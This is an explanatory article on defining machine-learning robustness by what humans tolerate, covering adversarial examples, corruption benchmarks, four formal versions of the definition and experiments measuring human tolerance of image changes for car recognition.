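# Defining machine robustness by what humans are robust to

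## Robustness, perturbations and adversarial examples

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving the right output, or at least the same output, when its input changes. A camera system that reads a road sign in sunshine and still reads it in drizzle is robust to drizzle. The definition does not specify which changes a system should withstand, so someone has to decide. For example, nobody expects a camera system to read a sign hidden behind a parked lorry.

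Under the human-tolerance definition of robustness, a change to a picture or recording that makes no difference to what a person sees or hears should make no difference to the system's output. This definition has several versions, which the next section separates. Many published robustness figures instead use a numerical limit on how much each pixel may change, though much of the case for that limit also came from what people can see.

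### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier turns a grid of numbers into a label. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers per picture. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, converts those numbers into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category, such as golden retriever or container ship. Its answer is the category with the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of test pictures on which that answer matches the label.

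A speech recogniser also takes in a long list of numbers, the height of the sound wave at thousands of moments per second, and puts out a string of words. A transcript with one wrong word is still mostly right, so researchers count errors by the word. Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone says "please turn off the kitchen lights before you go upstairs", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "turn on the kitchen lights before you go upstairs now". It has dropped "please", replaced "off" with "on" and added "now". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%. The measure counts all errors equally, so dropping "please" adds as much to the rate as replacing "off" with "on", even though only the second reverses the request.

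A perturbation is any change to such an input, whether chance, the weather or an attacker makes it.

### Robustness of what, and to what

The field has no agreed general definition of robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, examined the question because the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, and companies need to know what they have to demonstrate. They found many inconsistent definitions. In computer vision alone, researchers have used the word for accuracy on held-out test pictures, on pictures from a new source, and on noisy or blurred pictures, as well as for resistance to attack. Researchers who classify text have used it for how many words one can swap before the label changes. One group used it for insensitivity to errors in the model's own parameters rather than to changes in its inputs.

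The official texts give little help in defining robustness. The only international robustness standard that the EU had adopted at the time, a technical report on neural networks, defines it as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No camera system can meet that definition, because none can perform with its lens covered. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but gives no metric or threshold.

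Tamponi and colleagues propose asking of any claim both "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance has to hold steady) and "robustness to what" (which changes it has to hold steady under). They think the answers depend on the use, which seems right. Attackers matter a great deal for a self-driving car and perhaps not at all for a model that forecasts an epidemic. The human-tolerance definition is an answer to "robustness to what", and it applies only to tasks that a person can do by looking or listening.

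### Corruptions and adversarial examples

A corruption is a perturbation that no adversary chose: blur, frost on the lens, heavy compression, chatter in the background. An adversarial example is an input that somebody chose on purpose to make the system err. The distinction can sound like one of motive only, but it changes what one measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two quantities side by side. Write f for the classifier, x for a picture, y for its right label, c for a corruption drawn from some set C, and d for a change added to the pixel values:

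corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over all d with ‖d‖ < b of P( f(x + d) = y )

P is the probability over test pictures, ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and b is a small upper limit on that size. The two formulas differ almost only in that one takes an average and the other a minimum. A noise pattern that would appear once in a billion photographs barely changes the average, but it can determine the minimum by itself, because an attacker will look for it.

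To estimate the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities, making 75 corrupted versions. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, partly because networks trained on one type of blur in earlier work had failed to cope with others, and partly because people, by comparison, deal easily with photo filters they have never seen.

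They also defined a measure of stability, P( f(changed x) = f(x) ), which doesn't include the right label. A classifier that labels every picture "toaster" therefore gets a perfect score. It's easy to confuse giving the same output with giving the right one.

In vision research, as Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019, "robustness" had often come to mean only adversarial robustness, while speech researchers worked mostly on street noise, chatter and wind, which were common and unsolved problems. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe two attacks on speech systems. One used sounds that were unintelligible to people but that devices processed as commands. The other altered clean recordings so slightly that the result was 99% similar to the original but still fooled a speech-to-text system.

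Gilmer and colleagues use "adversarial example" for any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Much of the literature uses it more narrowly, for a correctly labelled input plus a small change. The narrower usage goes back to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and others, who found that slightly altering the pixels of a photograph could make a leading classifier change its correct label, even though people typically couldn't tell the two pictures apart.

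A picture of a panda in a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made adversarial examples famous. The figure shows a photograph that a network labelled "panda", a square of what looks like coloured static, and the same photograph with the static very faintly added. The two photographs look like the same panda to a reader, but the network labelled the second one "gibbon", with higher confidence than it had labelled the original "panda".

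### The norm-bounded definition

The panda suggests a requirement, and the standard definition writes it down. A classifier f is robust at a picture x, within a limit ε, if

for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, f(x + d) = f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into one number for their size. The usual choice is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may move up or down by at most 4 steps: a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. All 150,528 values may move at once, each in its own direction. (Other norms trade this off differently. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares, lets an attacker spend the whole budget on a few pixels.)

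With up to nine possible settings for each of 150,528 values, nobody can check every d. Instead, researchers run attacks, which are programs that search for a d that flips the label. They report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly both before and under every attack they tried. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack can lower it.

An ordinary classifier does terribly on this test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, includes one for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, it gets 94.78% accuracy on untouched pictures and 0.0% under attack with a limit of 8/255.

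Adversarial training is the best-known defence. For each batch of training pictures, the training program searches within the limit for the change to each picture that most increases the model's error. It does this by following the slope of the error and bringing any pixel value that exceeds the limit back within it. The program then adjusts the model to label the changed pictures correctly, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated model.

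*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled RobustBench's entries in July 2026. The most robust ImageNet model at 4/255, where an attacker can change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, had 78.80% accuracy on untouched photographs and 62.12% under attack. Of every 100 photographs, it gets about 21 wrong without an attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify about 17 more. The mean robust accuracy of the 30 listed models was 46.69%.

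The 62.12% ImageNet score may be too high, because a stronger attack on CIFAR-10 later cut the score of a model that used the same add-on method from 75.28% to 73.10%. The top leaderboard score is also probably not the best published result. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported beating the earlier ImageNet record for the maximum norm by 11.4 percentage points, using a very large model and web-scale data.

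Bunzel found that the listed ImageNet models were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate on untouched photographs than ordinary models of the same architecture. Their robustness also doesn't reliably carry over to other changes, such as fog, which people meet when driving. In *RobustBench*, the software package behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy fog, the ordinary model got 74.4% right and three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog isn't typical, since adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in that set.

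### The person behind the limit

The formula does not fix the value of ε. Suppose it were 128/255. Every colour value lies within 128 steps of mid-grey, so an attacker could turn any photograph into the same plain grey square. A classifier that was robust at two photographs would then have to give both of them the label it gives the grey square. The definition is absurd at that limit because a person can see that the panda is no longer in the picture.

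Small limits cause a similar problem. If the definition had to hold at every possible picture, the classifier would have to give everything the same label, because one could get from a panda to a lorry in steps of 4 and the label could never change along the way. So researchers test it at real photographs, where they can assume that a small step won't change what people would call the picture.

Laid out in order, the reasoning behind the standard definition goes something like this:

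1. People fix the labels. A photograph counts as a panda because people who look at it see a panda.
2. If a person can't tell x + d from x, that person gives both the same label.
3. So a classifier that gives them different labels has got at least one of them wrong.
4. No one has a formula for "a person can't tell". There is a formula for "no colour value moved by more than 4 steps", so researchers use that.

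The first three steps explain why the classifier should keep its answer. The fourth only replaces human perception with something a computer can check. Gilmer and colleagues write that many papers assume an attacker must be stealthy, then use "norm-based proxies for perception" to limit what the attacker may do. Human perception is the reference in the standard definition, and it is hidden only because the symbol ε replaces it.

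Not all work on norm-bounded robustness relies on human perception. Croce and colleagues list other uses for it, such as making models easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks, and for those purposes ε is just an adjustable parameter. But calling a model's changed label a *mistake* seems hard to justify unless a person sees no change in the input, or none that matters.

The stand-in had drifted from its purpose early on. By 2018, as Gilmer and colleagues remarked, the perturbations in newer papers were usually large enough to see. They also doubted that real attackers need to be stealthy at all. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Such people crop the video or film a television screen, which changes the pixel values enormously, but their audience doesn't care. Viewers must still be able to enjoy the fight,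 so human perception still limits what the pirate can do, but much more loosely than if nobody could be allowed to notice the change.

The norm is meant to stand in for a person, but the evidence is mixed on whether training a model to satisfy it makes the model classify images more as people do. Images designed to steer adversarially trained networks also affect human viewers, which suggests that it does. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a stricter test on four of the better robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers put in different categories, and sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each classifier matched the individual choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of the other participants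 matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The first of those results is weaker than it looks because exactly one of the two classifiers compared on each picture matches the person's choice, so the average over the four has to be 50%. The result can show only that none of the four matched people's choices notably better than the rest. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. Their choices matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. The gap could well be smaller on ordinary photographs, since these are strange images that a search program built to make classifiers disagree.

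## The definition by human tolerance and its four versions

Defining a system's robustness by what humans are robust to requires two choices. The first is whether being robust to a change means that people don't notice it, or that they notice it and still give the same answer. The second is whether the system, faced with such a change, must repeat its earlier output, give the right output, or give the same output as a person. These choices lead to four main definitions, which agree about the panda with faint static over it but disagree about many other cases.

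### Four versions

Let f(x) be a system's output on an input x, h(x) be what people report when they see or hear x, and y(x) be the ground truth (what is in the scene or what the speaker said). Let x′ be a changed version of x.

1. Indistinguishable changes must not alter the output. If people cannot tell x′ from x when they compare the two, then f(x′) = f(x).
2. Judgement-preserving changes must not alter the output. If h(x′) = h(x), then f(x′) = f(x), even if people notice the change.
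3. Wherever people are right, the system must be right. If h(x) = y(x), then f(x) = y(x).
4. The system must respond as people do, errors and doubts included. For every x, f(x) = h(x).

Short names for these are the indistinguishability, judgement, correctness and matching versions.

The formulas assume that everyone gives the same answer. People can disagree, so someone has to decide whether h(x) is the majority's answer, an answer everybody gives, or the full distribution of answers. The distribution suits the matching version best because that version includes people's doubts. If 70% of people call a blurred shape a car, 20% call it a van and 10% can't tell, the system should output those same percentages.

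The indistinguishability and judgement versions, like the measure of stability, only compare one output with another, so the classifier that labels everything "toaster" satisfies both. Researchers therefore usually start from a picture the system already labels correctly.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wrote the indistinguishability version as a formula in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They assume a true perceptual distance d*(x, x′), which measures how different two pictures look to people, and a threshold ε* up to which nobody can tell the two apart. The classifier must give the right label for every x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. The threshold may differ between pictures because a speck that is invisible on gravel can be easy to see against a clear sky.

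Nobody can compute d*, so researchers use substitutes, the simplest of which are pixel norms. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) describes robustness within a norm limit as a reasonable lower bound on robustness measured by human perception. This seems right as a minimum requirement, because a system that fails on tiny pixel changes fails on changes that people can't see. But a model's accuracy within the norm limit isn't a lower bound on its accuracy against all undetectable changes. The latter can be much lower, because people also miss some changes with a large norm, such as a one-pixel shift of the whole picture, an example from Gilmer and colleagues.

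### Six cases

The four versions give different results in the six cases below. The frost is thick but leaves the car recognisable. The sticker has a pattern that makes a classifier output "toaster". The command is a noise that a voice assistant carries out but people hear as static.

| Case | Indistinguishability | Judgement | Correctness | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise on a panda | Same output as before | Same output as before | "Panda" | "Panda" |
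| Heavy frost over a car | No requirement | Same output as before | "Car" | "Car", with as much doubt as people have |
| Sticker beside a banana | No requirement | Same output as before | "Banana" | "Banana" |
| A 3 redrawn as an 8 | No requirement | No requirement | "8" | "8" |
| Speech under traffic noise | No requirement | Same words, where listeners still report them | The right words, where listeners get them right | The listeners' words, mishearings included |
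| Command that sounds like static | No requirement | Depends on the comparison | Depends on what counts as the truth | No words |

The indistinguishability version applies only to the faint noise. A system could fail in all the other cases and still satisfy it.

As frost thickens, the judgement and correctness versions stop applying once people no longer recognise the car. Using either version therefore requires measuring the human-tolerated range, which is the range of a change over which people's performance doesn't drop. Hu and colleagues wrote requirements of this kind for car recognition in 2022. The matching version has no such cut-off. If a third of people start to answer "van" as the frost thickens, the system should also give "van" a third of the weight in its answer, even though the object is a car.

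People's reports about the banana depend on the question. When asked to name the main object, they say "banana" with or without the sticker. When asked to list everything on the table, they add the sticker, so their judgement changes and the judgement version no longer applies. The versions that mention h(x) therefore need a fixed question as well as a fixed picture.

A system that still answers "3" for the redrawn 3 shows excessive invariance, meaning that it fails to change its answer when the input has changed in a way that matters to people. This is an error only under the correctness and matching versions, because when tested from a given starting picture, the indistinguishability and judgement versions can forbid a change of output but never require one.

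If a lorry passes while someone says the earlier sentence, "please turn off the kitchen lights before you go upstairs", most listeners might mishear "kitchen" as "chicken" but catch every other word. The correctness version requires the system to get the other nine words right but allows any transcription of "kitchen", so the system may do better than the listeners. The matching version requires it to transcribe "chicken", which would suit a scientist building a model of human hearing but not a user who wants the lights off.

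The static is a harder case. An attacker may have recorded a person saying "unlock the door" and distorted the recording until listeners heard no words. If the static is compared with that recording, people's report has changed, so the judgement version sets no requirement. If it is compared with ordinary static, the report is the same, so the assistant should ignore it, as it ignores ordinary static. The correctness version similarly depends on what counts as the truth. If the truth is what the person said in the original recording, listeners have it wrong and there is no requirement. If the truth is that nobody is speaking to the assistant, listeners have it right and the assistant must not obey. Under the matching version, the assistant should transcribe no words because people hear none, so neither choice has to be made.

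### Which version implies which

The matching version implies the correctness version, because if f(x) = h(x) for every input, the system is right wherever people are right. It also implies the judgement version, because a system that copies people gives the same output whenever people give the same report.

Conversely, the judgement version implies the matching version if the system correctly labels just one clear photograph of each category and x′ may be any picture. Any other picture that people call a panda has the same human report as the clear panda photograph, so the judgement version requires the system to output "panda" for both. The same reasoning works for every category, so f(x) = h(x) for every picture to which people give a single label. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who must keep the particular cat in a given photograph from one who may submit any picture of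 a cat, and the derivation needs the second, looser rule.

The correctness version implies the judgement version only for inputs about which people are right. For example, if everybody mistakes a waxwork for a living man in two photographs, the judgement version requires the system to give the same output for both. The correctness version requires nothing for these photographs, so the system may label one a waxwork and the other a man. If people never made mistakes about a task, the correctness and matching versions would be the same.

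The indistinguishability version follows from the others only if people give the same label to any two pictures they can't tell apart. This can't be true of every picture, although Gilmer and colleagues call undetectable changes "axiomatically content-preserving". If the panda in the earlier example turns into a lorry in steps too small for anyone to detect, a viewer who looks at the pictures one at a time says "panda" at the start and something else by the end. At some step, the viewer's answer changes between two pictures they can't tell apart. The matching version requires a new output at that step, which the indistinguishability version forbids.

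If h(x) is the distribution of many people's answers, the share who say "panda" may fall by only a fraction of a per cent at each step, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The indistinguishability version is reasonable only for pictures some distance from any such border.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) makes a much more general argument of this kind. A person who gives each possible image one label or none divides the set of all images into classes, just as a program does, so the paper's mathematical limits on how robust any classifier can be also apply to people. It concludes that a system aligned with human vision "ought not be robust to small perturbations", because human vision isn't. This is a fair warning against demanding robustness everywhere. But nearly all possible images look like static to people, so limits derived from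 the full set may have little bearing on ordinary photographs.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

The indistinguishability and judgement versions start from an existing input, but many attackers don't. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit. Some must make an undetectable change to a given input, and others may change it in any way that keeps its content. Others create an input from scratch that must look unsuspicious or carry a certain message, as a spammer does when drawing an advertisement as an image to get it past a filter. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to various faces or masks has none of these constraints. The spammer's image has no original to compare it with, so only the correctness and matching versions, which apply to single inputs, set a requirement for the filter.

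Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well a norm-bounded defence holds up against changes that only have to preserve the content. They took the best defence of the time on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One attack kept every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit unchanged and altered the rest of the background without limit. Anyone could still read the digits, but the defence's accuracy under this attack was 0%. A much cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and found an error within six tries half the time.

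In the same year, two groups dropped the starting picture altogether. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x for which

o(x) ≠ f(x),

where o is an oracle that gives the true label, "consistent with human judgments". The oracle covers only images that look realistic to people. An ordinary norm-bounded adversarial example meets this definition too, with the extra condition that x lies close to a labelled picture. Song and colleagues argue that a vandal who can put stickers on a stop sign could also replace it with a new sign in another font or size, provided that drivers still see a stop sign. A classifier with no unrestricted adversarial examples would satisfy the correctness version on every realistic image. It would satisfy the matching version as well, since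 the oracle treats people's label as the truth.

To find such images, Song and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a requested digit, then searched its settings for drawings that a classifier mislabelled. Their targets included two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can flip the label. The stronger defence had this proof for 94.2% of the digits, covering changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The researchers made 1,000 mislabelled drawings for each digit and showed each drawing to five paid workers, who could also say it was not a digit. An attack counted only if a majority saw the requested digit, which happened for 88.8% of the drawings made against the stronger defence.

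Song and colleagues point out that the proof still holds because it covers only small changes to existing pictures. When the generator tried to draw a 1 that would fool that classifier, the workers saw a 1 only 57.3% of the time. Without their labels, the researchers would have counted many badly drawn 1s as the classifier's mistakes. The researchers also chose tasks with easy labels and avoided CIFAR-10, whose categories they thought were more ambiguous for the workers.

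Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed turning the idea into a contest with prizes. Defenders submit a program that labels any image "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its full code and may submit any images they like, up to ten a day per team. An attack succeeds only if the human judges all agree that the image is obviously a bird, or all agree that it is obviously a bicycle, and the program gives the other answer. In symbols, if every judge answers k, the program's answer f(x) must be k or "abstain". A program can't win by always abstaining, because it must label at least 80% of a private set of clean images and make no mistakes on those it labels. Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days.

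This is the correctness version, except that ambiguous pictures don't count and a program may decline to answer. These exceptions also deal with the chain of undetectable steps. The judges will disagree or be unable to tell on some of the pictures between one they all call a bird and one they all call a bicycle, and a program can change its answer there without breaking the rules. Defenders could appeal against the judges' verdict on an image, so the vote wasn't quite final even in this contest. Checking an attack under this rule requires asking people, which is slow compared with the automatic attacks that researchers run against norm-bounded models.

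### The argument for the definition

The case for using people as the standard extends the reasoning behind the norm limit to changes that people notice. It has four steps:

1. Human judgement fixes the right answer in tasks such as naming the object in a photograph.
2. People keep their judgement across a given change.
3. So the right answer has not changed.
4. So the system's output should not change.

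Much depends on how strongly one reads the first premise. On a strong reading, the right label for a picture just is the label that people give it, and then the correctness and matching versions come to the same thing. On a weaker reading, people are good judges of what is in a photograph but can be wrong, and the argument supports only the correctness version. For some tasks even the weak reading fails, because ground truth outranks what people report. Whether 91 is a prime number doesn't depend on how many people say yes in a hurry. (It's 7 times 13.)

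The first premise is also open to objection for ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2019 that standard image collections contain patterns that predict the label very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to humans. A classifier that relies on these patterns does well on new photographs from the same source, but tiny changes to the patterns can flip its answer. Nothing in the data marks this as a mistake, so Ilyas and colleagues describe the notion of robustness as "human-specified". Their finding doesn't refute the premise, but anyone who uses the premise has to defend it as a choice about what the task is. The choice is easy to defend for a pedestrian detector, which is meant to find pedestrians and not a faint texture that usually accompanies them in photographs. It's harder to defend where the faint pattern carries real information that people miss.

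The second premise is an empirical claim that researchers have to test separately for each kind and strength of change. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people detect a difference depends on how long they may look and whether they have a reason to search for one.

On the strong reading, the third step follows from the two premises. On the weak reading, it follows only if people were right both times, since they could also repeat a mistake or fail to notice that the truth has changed.

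The fourth step doesn't quite follow. Suppose a system labels a panda "gibbon" and then, after a little noise is added, labels it "panda". The output has improved, although the right answer hasn't changed. An unchanged right answer implies only that the system should give that answer both times. So the argument directly supports the correctness version, but it supports the judgement version only for inputs the system got right to begin with. It also doesn't rule out abstaining, which Brown and colleagues allow. For example, a home assistant that isn't sure it heard the name of the person you want to text can ask you to repeat it.

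A further argument for the definition is that people already have this robustness, so engineers who aim for it know that a physical system can achieve it. They have no such assurance if they aim to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no system does.

That is weaker support than it sounds, because it gives no method and sets no date. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI products, as sensitive to small perturbations and new contexts in a way that the human brain isn't. It cites a 2021 paper for this, so the claim is poor evidence about the newest models. It suggests that the training data may be one cause, because labels and descriptions written by people capture only surface regularities in what people perceive. If so, the labels alone may not convey the robustness of the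 people who wrote them.

The other argument for the definition is that it needs no list of attacks in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues note that defences usually fail to generalise to unforeseen kinds of attack, and that training on several kinds at once tends to weaken the defence against each. They trained a classifier against changes that were small according to a computed approximation of human perception. Its accuracy was 68% under an attack that slightly warps the picture, which they hadn't used in training. Under the same attack, accuracy was 76% for a classifier trained on that attack and 15% for one trained on changes with a small Euclidean norm.

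A standard taken from people, even an approximate one, can cover changes that nobody listed. But testing the definition still requires someone to choose particular changes. Gilmer and colleagues suggest withholding whole families of content-preserving changes from training and testing on those, which catches systems that have only learnt to handle the changes they were trained on.

### Minimum, target or upper limit

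People who accept the same version can use it differently, treating human robustness as a minimum that a system must reach, a target it should match, or an upper limit.

It isn't clear who first defined robustness in roughly the words "robust to whatever humans are robust to". The 2018 papers build the idea into their rules without stating it that way. Shah and Raj come close in a set of lecture slides, writing that ideal models should be invariant to everything humans are. The most natural reading of this is the judgement version as a minimum requirement, since a model that ignored even more changes would also satisfy it.

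Hu and Dong (2021), in *A design of human-like robust AI machines in object identification*, also set a minimum. They define robustness as acting correctly under any type of disturbance, and "human-like robustness" as the part of a machine's robustness that it shares with people. Machines may have other kinds, such as detecting the digital watermark in a copyrighted image. Because this definition requires correct action, it is closest to the correctness version. Their example is two crops of the famous panda picture. One shows an ear and an eye, and a person can still tell that it's a panda. A person can't tell anything from the other. If a machine identifies the second crop and explains its answer sensibly, Hu and Dong count it as having more human-like robustness than its operator.

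That is hard to reconcile with their definition, since a machine can't share more robustness with a person than the person has. It makes more sense if the standard is the whole human population, as they suggest elsewhere in the paper, because a machine could then be more robust than one operator and still be within what some people can do. The paper is only a proposal, with no algorithm or experiment.

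Other researchers aim to match people. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Robust Machine Learning* group, for example, states its goal as machine vision systems that "see and understand the world like humans". *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) connects this target to the minimum. Researchers choose norm limits so small that people should be unaffected, so a model trained to ignore the same changes should become more like human vision. Reznik and colleagues' tests of four robust classifiers suggest that this training brings a model only partly in line with human vision. A model that meets the minimum ignores some of what people ignore, but it can still differ from them on everything else.

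An upper limit can mean a limit on which of a system's answers count as errors. If no person can read a digit, nobody should count the system's answer as an error. Brown and colleagues use human judgment this way when they throw out ambiguous pictures. An upper limit can also mean a limit on what the system may respond to, so that it never acts on something people can't perceive.

These versions classify some cases differently. Suppose a roadside camera reads a number plate in fog too thick for any driver to see through, and a voice assistant carries out a command hidden in static. Both are responding to something people can't perceive, so both fail under a strict upper limit, but both are acceptable under a minimum. Most people would want the camera to read the plate but wouldn't want the assistant to carry out the command. The difference is that the number is really on the plate, whereas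 nobody in the room has asked the assistant for anything.

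## Measuring what people tolerate in images

An engineer applying the judgement or correctness version to frost on a camera lens has to know how much frost people can see through. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of each of eight kinds of image change people can tolerate when recognising cars, then turned the results into requirements that a program can check. This is probably the fullest attempt to make the human-tolerance definition testable, and its details show many of the definition's practical difficulties.

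### Scoring how much a picture has changed

The simplest way to measure a change to an image is by the setting of the program that makes it, such as how much brightness it adds. But the same setting affects different images differently. Extra brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash out a car in a bright one.

Hu and colleagues therefore score the effect on the picture. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information a person could still get from the changed picture. A VIF of 1 means all of it and 0 means none. They define the visual change from x to x′ as

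Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

A separate formula predicts whether the change is invisible. The result runs from 0 to 1 for every kind of change, so frost and blur get scores on the same scale.

VIF suits only changes that weaken the picture's signal or add noise to it locally, such as blur and compression. It doesn't suit rotation or sideways shifts, which the requirements don't cover.

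Hu and colleagues chose the image changes from 50 in two software collections. They first kept the 45 that match an entry on a checklist of hazards for computer vision, such as an out-of-focus camera. Of those, they kept the 31 that can vary continuously, then picked one for each hazard, which left eight.

### Two requirements

Hu and colleagues wrote two requirements, which correspond roughly to the correctness and judgement versions. The limits t_c and t_p come from experiments with people.

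- **Correctness preservation:** the system's accuracy on changed pictures with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction preservation:** on changed pictures with Δv ≤ t_p, the system must keep its original answer at least as often as it does after very slight changes.

Prediction preservation measures its baseline on slightly changed pictures because a system always makes the same prediction for an unchanged picture, which would make the baseline 100%. The method doesn't require labels for the test pictures, which helps when they come from cameras already in use.

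In a small example from the paper, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, satisfies correctness preservation but fails prediction preservation. It satisfies the first because its accuracy is a third on both the original photographs (one of three) and the brightened copies (two of six). It fails the second because it keeps its answer on all three of the slightly brightened copies but on only five of the six copies overall.

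Correctness preservation is also weaker than the correctness version because it compares the system's performance only with its own performance on the original images. A classifier that misclassifies two in three photographs can pass, even if people classify all of them correctly.

### The human-tolerated range

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that limits how much further the brain can process the picture. The participant then made a forced choice between "car" and "not car". People with longer to look might well tolerate more.

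For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures from ImageNet. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers in total. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, so the human figure for prediction preservation comes from comparing different people's answers.

To find the thresholds, the researchers sorted the pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find where human performance fell significantly below its starting level. They repeated the experiment with four of the changes on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller.

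| Change | ImageNet: accuracy (t_c) | ImageNet: same answer (t_p) | CIFAR-10: accuracy (t_c) | CIFAR-10: same answer (t_p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
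| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

Under the frost requirements, a system that recognises cars must maintain its accuracy for visual changes of up to 0.84 and keep giving the same answers for changes of up to 0.91. Both limits cover much larger changes than adding faint static to a picture of a panda. By the formula's estimate, a picture at 0.84 has lost 84% of its visual information.

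The thresholds are high partly because the task is easy. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred shape is a taxi or a van can still say it's a car, and someone who sees nothing has an even chance of guessing right. A task with more categories would probably give lower thresholds.

Changes with the same visual-change score can also differ in how hard they are for people. People coped with blur up to a score of 0.98, but with colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours, only up to 0.48. A single threshold therefore won't work for all eight changes, and each needs its own human data.

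In the contrast row, people's accuracy held steady up to 0.77, but their answers began to change at 0.28. This can happen if people start getting different pictures wrong. Suppose they get 90 of 100 pictures right both before and after the contrast changes, but the ten they get wrong are all different. Then 20 answers have changed, although accuracy is still 90%.

"Tolerated" here means only that the experiment detected no drop. With more participants, the same test would detect smaller drops, so the thresholds would probably be lower.

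The thresholds seem fairly stable within ImageNet. Hu and colleagues recomputed the human performance curves from random subsets of 60% of the pictures and found no significant difference. But the thresholds don't carry over to CIFAR-10, where the limit for JPEG compression drops from 0.94 to 0.60. Hu and colleagues accept that human data are specific to a task, a kind of picture and a class of changes. A company that wanted the same requirements for pedestrians, or for drawing a box around each car, would have to repeat the experiment.

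### Checking a network against the thresholds

The checking program tested ResNet50 under Gaussian noise by drawing 200 batches of 50 ImageNet photographs and adding noise that produced a visual change of up to 0.91. ResNet50 got 99.53% of the original photographs right and 99.08% of the noisy ones. The estimated drop in accuracy is 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points.

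The system passes only if the program can be 95% confident that the true shortfall is zero or less. For a normal distribution, the upper bound lies 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate:

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145.

This is above zero, so ResNet50 fails correctness preservation. It also fails prediction preservation, with a bound of 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested passed at 95% confidence, but the test fails any model that hasn't been shown to meet the requirement. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a model could pass only by being about one percentage point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. ResNet50 gets 99.53% of the clean ones right, so it would need more than 100% on the noisy ones. A model with fewer errors would have a somewhat smaller standard deviation, and larger batches would reduce it further.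 The ImageNet models' failure is therefore weak evidence that they recognize cars less robustly than people do. Their estimated loss of accuracy was never much above half a percentage point, and several kept their answers slightly more often than required.

The CIFAR-10 models give better evidence of a gap. Their accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8 percentage points when images were changed within the range that humans tolerate. The largest fall was under contrast changes, where one model's accuracy went from 99.36% to 91.33%.

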